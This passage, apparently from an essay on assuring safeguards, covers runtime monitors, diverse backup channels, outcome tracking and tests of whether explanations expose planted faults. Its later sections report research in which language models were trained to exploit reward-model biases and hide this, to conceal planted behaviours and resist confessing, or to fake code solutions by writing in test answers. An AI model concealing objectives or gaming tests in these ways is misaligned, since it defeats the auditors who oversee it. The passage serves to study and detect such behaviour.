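- The prediction monitor checks what could happen next if the real tank deviates from the model by a limited amount. If the true flow can exceed the command by 0.1, the highest acceptable command is 0.4, because 9 + 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 10.

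The model monitor may not react until the tank is already in danger, so the prediction monitor is necessary. But its guarantee holds only if the real deviation stays within the assumed limit. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible for a system that might be arbitrarily far from its model.

On the wet floor, a model monitor would detect that the warehouse robot was slowing only half as fast as the model predicted, but too late for the robot to stop before the shelf. A prediction monitor that allowed for half-strength brakes would not have let the robot hold its speed in the first place. The engineers would have needed to anticipate only weak braking, not water as its cause. But the robot would have to allow 2 metres instead of 1 for stopping from that speed, on dry floors as well as wet ones.

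Like the filter by Cao and Bansal, these monitors compare predictions with new observations. They compare physical quantities instead of latent states, so no encoder can discard the relevant one. But they depend on the gauge. If it always reads 1 litre too low, a tank with 9 litres appears to hold 8, and the controller may choose a flow of 1 litre per second. Two seconds later the tank has to hold 11 litres and has overflowed, but the gauge reads 10, exactly as predicted. All the tests pass because the constant error cancels out when the monitor compares one reading with the next.

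*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends *ModelPlex* to systems whose sensors only partly reveal the true state. Someone still has to assume how wrong a sensor can be, and that assumption needs support from outside the sensor. The monitors also test the model only in situations that arise. A robot that spends the day on dry concrete can pass every test without providing any evidence about whether the model holds in the wet loading bay.

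### A measurement the safeguard does not use

Weighing the tank would expose the faulty gauge immediately. For self-driving cars, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of comparing distances measured by laser (lidar) with those from a pair of cameras. A different kind of sensor can also supply information that the first did not, as the infrared camera did for the pan of wax.

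Sensors of the same kind add less protection. Ashmore and colleagues note that two working air-data sensors on one aircraft will hardly ever give very different readings, so feeding them to two copies of a program protects mainly against a broken sensor. If the program mishandles a situation, both copies probably will. Comparing two sensors of the same kind can also miss a fault they share, which was possible with the two vanes on the 737 MAX.

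A separate sensor is also of little use if its warning has to pass through the system it is meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its four engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks. The one judged healthier was in charge, but one of its faults prevented it from sending commands to the pumps.

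A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. But the aircraft's warning computer used that warning only if both control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger the warning at any time. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a better signal, the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which would have been abnormal much earlier in the flight. For the same reason that the investigators wanted the device to work independently, the ward's chest band should alert the nurses without going through the alarm's software.

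Another accident shows the danger of false alarms. In May 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the main flight displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen an unreliable sign of a fault and attached a drastic response to it.

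If the chest band gives one false alarm per patient per day and each takes a nurse four minutes to check, the ward loses two hours of nursing time a day. *R-BED* defines three probabilities that can be used to estimate the band's benefit: that a monitor detects a failure, that someone then intervenes in time, and that the intervention contains the harm. Suppose the band detects 80% of the emergencies the alarm misses, a nurse arrives in time for 75% of those, and treatment works for two thirds of those patients. The band then prevents harm in 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 40% of the missed emergencies, which is half its detection rate. It would not help patients whose breathing stays normal, such as some with a dangerous heart rhythm.

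### Tracking outcomes

To test the training records and the label, the hospital has to follow up its patients, including those who triggered no alarm. If staff review only the alerts, they can count false alarms but won't find missed emergencies. Staff also need a broader measure of outcomes than the model's label. If a patient triggers no alarm and dies on the ward because intensive care was full, that should count as a missed emergency.

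Using the alarm changes the outcomes. Suppose 100 patients would become dangerously ill without a warning, the alarm flags 60 of them, and the nurses' response keeps 45 of those from getting worse. The records will show 55 emergencies, only 15 of them flagged. The alarm appears to catch 27% of emergencies when it catches 60%, and its 45 successes look like false alarms.

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the alarm without showing anyone the results, as Dutta and colleagues did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. The records then include all 100 emergencies, except those that ordinary care prevents, and the 60 flags are counted correctly. But nobody acts on the correct warnings during the trial. The hospital also can't learn from it how nurses will respond to the alerts or their explanations, so it has to study that separately.

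The silent trial should take place where the alarm will be used. A trial at the hospital that supplied the training data would leave one row of the table untested, and a model can do much worse at a new hospital, as the outside test of Epic's first sepsis model showed. Testing on simulated patients would be quicker and safer, but Wang and colleagues note that when a world model is used as the evaluator, its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test and how well its conditions cover real use. A simulator built from the same records as the alarm would therefore be a poor substitute for new patients.

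Emergencies are rare on a single ward, so this evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the developers promise that the alarm misses 10% of emergencies, and the ward has two emergencies a month. After six months, the hospital investigates if the alarm has missed at least three of the 12. If the true miss rate is 30%, the hospital will investigate about 75% of the time. If the developers' figure is right, it will still investigate 11% of the time. Combining results from several similar wards would provide evidence faster, but it could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

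A very rare fault may not appear even in a very large record. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, disabling several of its braking aids. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known case. Tracking outcomes also reveals a fault only after it has affected someone, so the hospital cannot use tracking in place of the chest band.

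### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Adding a check helps, but it is hard to calculate by how much because nobody knows how strongly the check's errors correlate with the safeguard's. Littlewood and Rushby found a special case where the calculation doesn't need that correlation. Their work grew out of the two protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. It was required to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

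Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Ignoring hardware breakdowns, the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so once p_A is known, learning this fact does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

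P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

For two complex channels, the corresponding formula includes the covariance of their difficulty functions, which engineers can rarely estimate. The bound avoids this problem because engineers only need to know about B how likely it is to have any fault at all, not how often it fails on the demands that are hard for A. Mathematical proof and exhaustive analysis can help estimate that likelihood for a very simple device, but not for a large learned model.

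In practice, p_A and p_B are uncertain, and a doubt about one may be a doubt about the other. If both channels rely on the same requirements, for example, a mistake there could affect both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to the two channels, which gives approximately

P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' overall probabilities. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, the result is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If years of work reduced both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Any further improvement would have to come from reducing what the channels share.

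A shared sensor has the same effect when B only monitors A. Suppose A fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one undetected failure in ten million hours. If a sensor they share causes both to fail once in a million hours, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, eleven times as much. An explanation computed from A's own model shares all of that model's errors, so even a simple explanation cannot replace B.

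Later work has qualified the result. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, shows that the assumptions can stop being cautious once engineers have observed failures. If we assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does, then a single demand on which A fails and B works would prove that B is perfect. The system would then appear incapable of failing, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from one test. The assumptions remain cautious when tests reveal no failures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, have also studied a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

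A simple backup also adds false alarms, since it can shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong. Even perfect code can carry out an inadequate rule. If the chest band's software alerts the nurses whenever a patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute, engineers could probably prove that it always does so. But some patients will become dangerously ill while breathing more slowly than that, and others will breathe faster only because they have just climbed the stairs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend leaving the link between a rule and the danger it is meant to detect out of the claim of perfection, and treating it as a matter of reliability, which can vary from case to case. The hospital would have to measure that reliability from what happens to its patients.

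## Testing explanations against known faults

By following up patients, the hospital can learn how often its alarm misses an emergency, but not whether the alarm's explanations would have exposed the misses. To find that out, researchers can plant a known error in a model, show people the explanations, and count how often those people notice the error.

Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in copies of the warehouse robot's filter, one per copy, and operators who read the explanations find 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could be lower or higher. If it were 68%, operators would find 18 or more about one time in 40, and if it were just under 99%, they would find 18 or fewer about as rarely. These two rates are the limits of the 95% confidence interval. Finding 180 of 200 faults would narrow the interval to between 85% and 94%.

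A missed fault is a case where the explanation looks sound although the safeguard is wrong, so the share of faults missed estimates q in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. In that calculation, a sound-looking explanation raised confidence in the safeguard from 90% to 98.8% when q was 10%. At the pessimistic end of the interval, q is 32% and confidence rises only to 96.4%.

Operators should also review some copies without a fault, because someone who rejects every copy will find all 20 faults. A second group should look for the faults without seeing the explanations. If that group also finds 18, the explanations did not help operators find more faults.

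The total can also hide differences between kinds of fault. Suppose 16 of the faults were absurd numbers, such as a braking deceleration of 200 metres per second squared, and operators found them all. The other four were missing variables, such as water on the floor, and operators found two. The detection rate for missing variables is then 50%, with an interval from 7% to 93%, which is too wide to show how reliably operators find such faults.

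### Scrambling a model's weights

An explanation that hardly depends on a model can't reveal the model's faults. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model by planting about the largest fault possible. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones. They did this layer by layer, starting at the output, until nothing the network had learned was left. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorized more than 95% of the random labels, which left them able only to guess on new images.

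Scrambling the network's weights should change the heat maps. It substantially changed those from the gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the output, and from GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network. But it hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without having learned anything.

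Other methods, including one that multiplies the gradient by the brightness of each pixel, gave mixed results. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are. As a result, a white digit on a black background stays visible in the map of a scrambled network. The scrambling destroyed the information about which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but an analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted the map.

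*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the weight randomization test depends on the task. When an image contains a single object, a correct map and an outline of the object may look alike. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed. Its failure in 2018 is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it seemed. Developers still use weight randomization as a routine check, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own heat maps.

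The warehouse robot's explanation would easily pass a randomization test, because scrambling the braking figure in the filter would change the stopping distance in the explanation. But on the wet floor, the unscrambled filter would still wrongly give 1 metre. Randomization can expose an explanation that is unfaithful to the model, but it can't detect the model's errors about the world.

### Shortcuts that readers do not suspect

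Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more realistic test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in the training images for networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognized dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

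They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to the tagged class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. They knew exactly what a correct heat map should highlight, whereas researchers studying natural shortcuts in X-ray models have to work out what the network is using.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps of networks with the shortcut highlighted it. On a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1, the bone-age maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against the correct pattern. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same pattern, so a reader could have blamed the tag when it was harmless. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

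A reader who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. For three of the four heat-map methods, the maps of these images from normal bone-age networks and from networks with the shortcut had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but a difference on untagged images doesn't indicate that a tag is the cause.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings:

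| | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only participants who had both this test and the warning rejected the faulty network. Without the warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, but the influential training images lowered the normal network's rating just as much.

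In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple images of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network relied on the shortcut. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

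Better tools for reading explanations might therefore help. However, the classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 networks, each labeled by whether it used the shortcut, and no one would have such labels for a shortcut they didn't suspect.

### Changing Texas to California

Some explanations describe a step inside the model, and researchers can test these by altering that step. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a "Texas" feature, a pattern of internal activity associated with that concept, became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

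The experiment could have refuted the explanation. If the model had learned to go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the Texas feature merely happened to be active, replacing the feature would not have changed the answer.

However, the researchers found the feature using the method in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a language model with a more readable component trained to approximate them. The features belong to this substitute and may not match how the original model divides up its work. But the original model produced "Sacramento", and this predicted change would probably not have appeared if the substitute had badly misrepresented the computation. The remaining risk is that the substitute is missing an important step, which researchers would then be unable to find and alter.

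Experiments that edit the prompt can test an explanation directly. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looked for the causes of odd behaviour by changing prompts and sampling new answers. One prompt contained a short function that takes two inputs, "max" and "min", picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B wrongly gave a range such as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which is strong evidence that the names caused it.

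An explanation can correctly identify what caused a model's answer even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of the country containing Perth. Replacing its Australia feature with one for France might produce "Paris", which would support the explanation that the model first identifies the country. But "Sydney" would still be wrong, because Australia's capital is Canberra. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) accept removing or replacing part of a model as evidence for an explanation, but note that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong".

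### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators have to find a planted fault without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

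The training data seem to have been important. According to Šekrst and Geld, auditors with the tools of the time could not identify the objective without that data, though an AI agent with a natural language autoencoder later identified it without the data.

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into language models in four ways, which gave 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could question a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

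With questions alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, had a second model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue. It did not examine the suspect model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models. For models that had been taught the behaviour through documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger kind of training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

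Sometimes a tool provided the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The tool showed internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A detection rate therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so a rate measured with experts may not hold for other readers.

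### Planted faults and natural ones

How researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the models had learned the same 14 behaviours. Some of these models may simply have shown their behaviour more strongly than others.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for that difference. They used several training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator then tried to identify the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

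It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average for models trained directly, but only 16.3% for models that acquired the quirk by imitating those models' answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into a model's ordinary training data, it succeeded 10.8% of the time. They suggest that text written specially to teach a quirk has an unnatural style, which may leave traces that make the quirk easier to find. Their best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a real system may not have.

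Some planted faults are deliberately distinctive. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models hidden objectives such as promoting Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand. They found internal features that activated most strongly on text naming the product, and suppressing such features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. This is good evidence that the features caused the behaviour. But the method compares a model with a set of reference models, and the researchers had chosen objectives that none of the reference models shared. A mistake that every model had learned from similar training data would be much harder to find this way.

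Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, on behaviour that nobody had planted. Another language model read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming a function's inputs, and estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. Its estimates were no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read the conversation alone, although all of the tools had helped in earlier auditing games.

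Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk tends to appear as something out of place, such as a secret word that isn't in the prompt. The cause of a natural error is often already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so finding it in the activations reveals little. An investigator needs to know that the names caused the error. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

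Auditing games are an imperfect comparison, because predicting an edit's effect is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, and some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Still, it would be unwise to assume that operators who found 18 of 20 planted faults would find 90% of natural ones.

### Scores that training has already used

A good result means little if the explanation's training rewarded that exact result. Šekrst and Geld propose checking an explanation with a test that its training could not have adapted to.

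In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured the reconstruction score, which training rewards, and also gave the autoencoders tests with known answers. In one test, the autoencoders' descriptions had to reveal when a passage of prose was written. In another, they had to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

Scores on all the tests rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction score kept improving, but the scores on these two tests fell. A developer who watched only the reconstruction score would have concluded that the descriptions were still becoming more useful.

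Changing the reward can create a similar problem. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones throughout training, the descriptions eventually became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false. Adding this reward only for 50 rounds at the end made the claims more accurate without much harm to most other scores.

Engineers can make the same mistake without training a model. If they keep revising the robot's display until operators find all 20 planted faults, they have fitted the display to those faults. To estimate a detection rate, they need new faults, preferably planted by someone who did not design the display.

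### When conditions change

An explanation can also be accurate on familiar data and fail when conditions change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a theorem that compares the true relation between circumstances and outcomes with the predictions someone would make from the explanation. In the theorem, the average errors of the two differ by at most a small amount ε₀ on familiar data, but the explanation's average error is at least δ higher on some group of cases, A.

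Now let a share λ of new cases come from A, while the rest resemble the familiar data. As long as no single error can be unlimited in size, the explanation's average error exceeds that of the true relation by at least

λδ − ε₀.

This follows because the cases from A add at least λδ to the difference, and the familiar cases can reduce it by at most ε₀.

For example, an operator uses a robot's explanation to predict whether the robot will stop in time. The prediction is always right on dry floors and wrong 80% of the time on wet floors. If 1% of trips are on wet floors, the operator is wrong on only 0.8% of trips. The robot then moves to a loading bay, where a quarter of its trips are always on wet floors and 1% of the remaining trips are too. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.008 = 19.2%. The exact rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 20.6%.

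In this example, the explanation is still faithful to the filter, but the filter's model fails. The same algebra applies if the explanation is compared with the safeguard's model instead of the world. A simplified explanation can then become unfaithful when conditions change, because the cases it left out become common.

Li's title is stronger than the theorem, which applies only if the explanation is wrong somewhere. The theorem also does not give the probability that conditions will change in the harmful direction. Li proposes using a set of explanations instead of one. This would help if they fail in different cases, but explanations that all assume a dry floor will fail together.

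A change in the mix of faults affects a detection rate in the same way. In the test of the robot's filter, operators found all 16 absurd numbers but only two of the four missing variables. If faults in the warehouse are half absurd numbers and half missing variables, the expected detection rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, instead of the 90% measured in the test. The 50% comes from only four faults.
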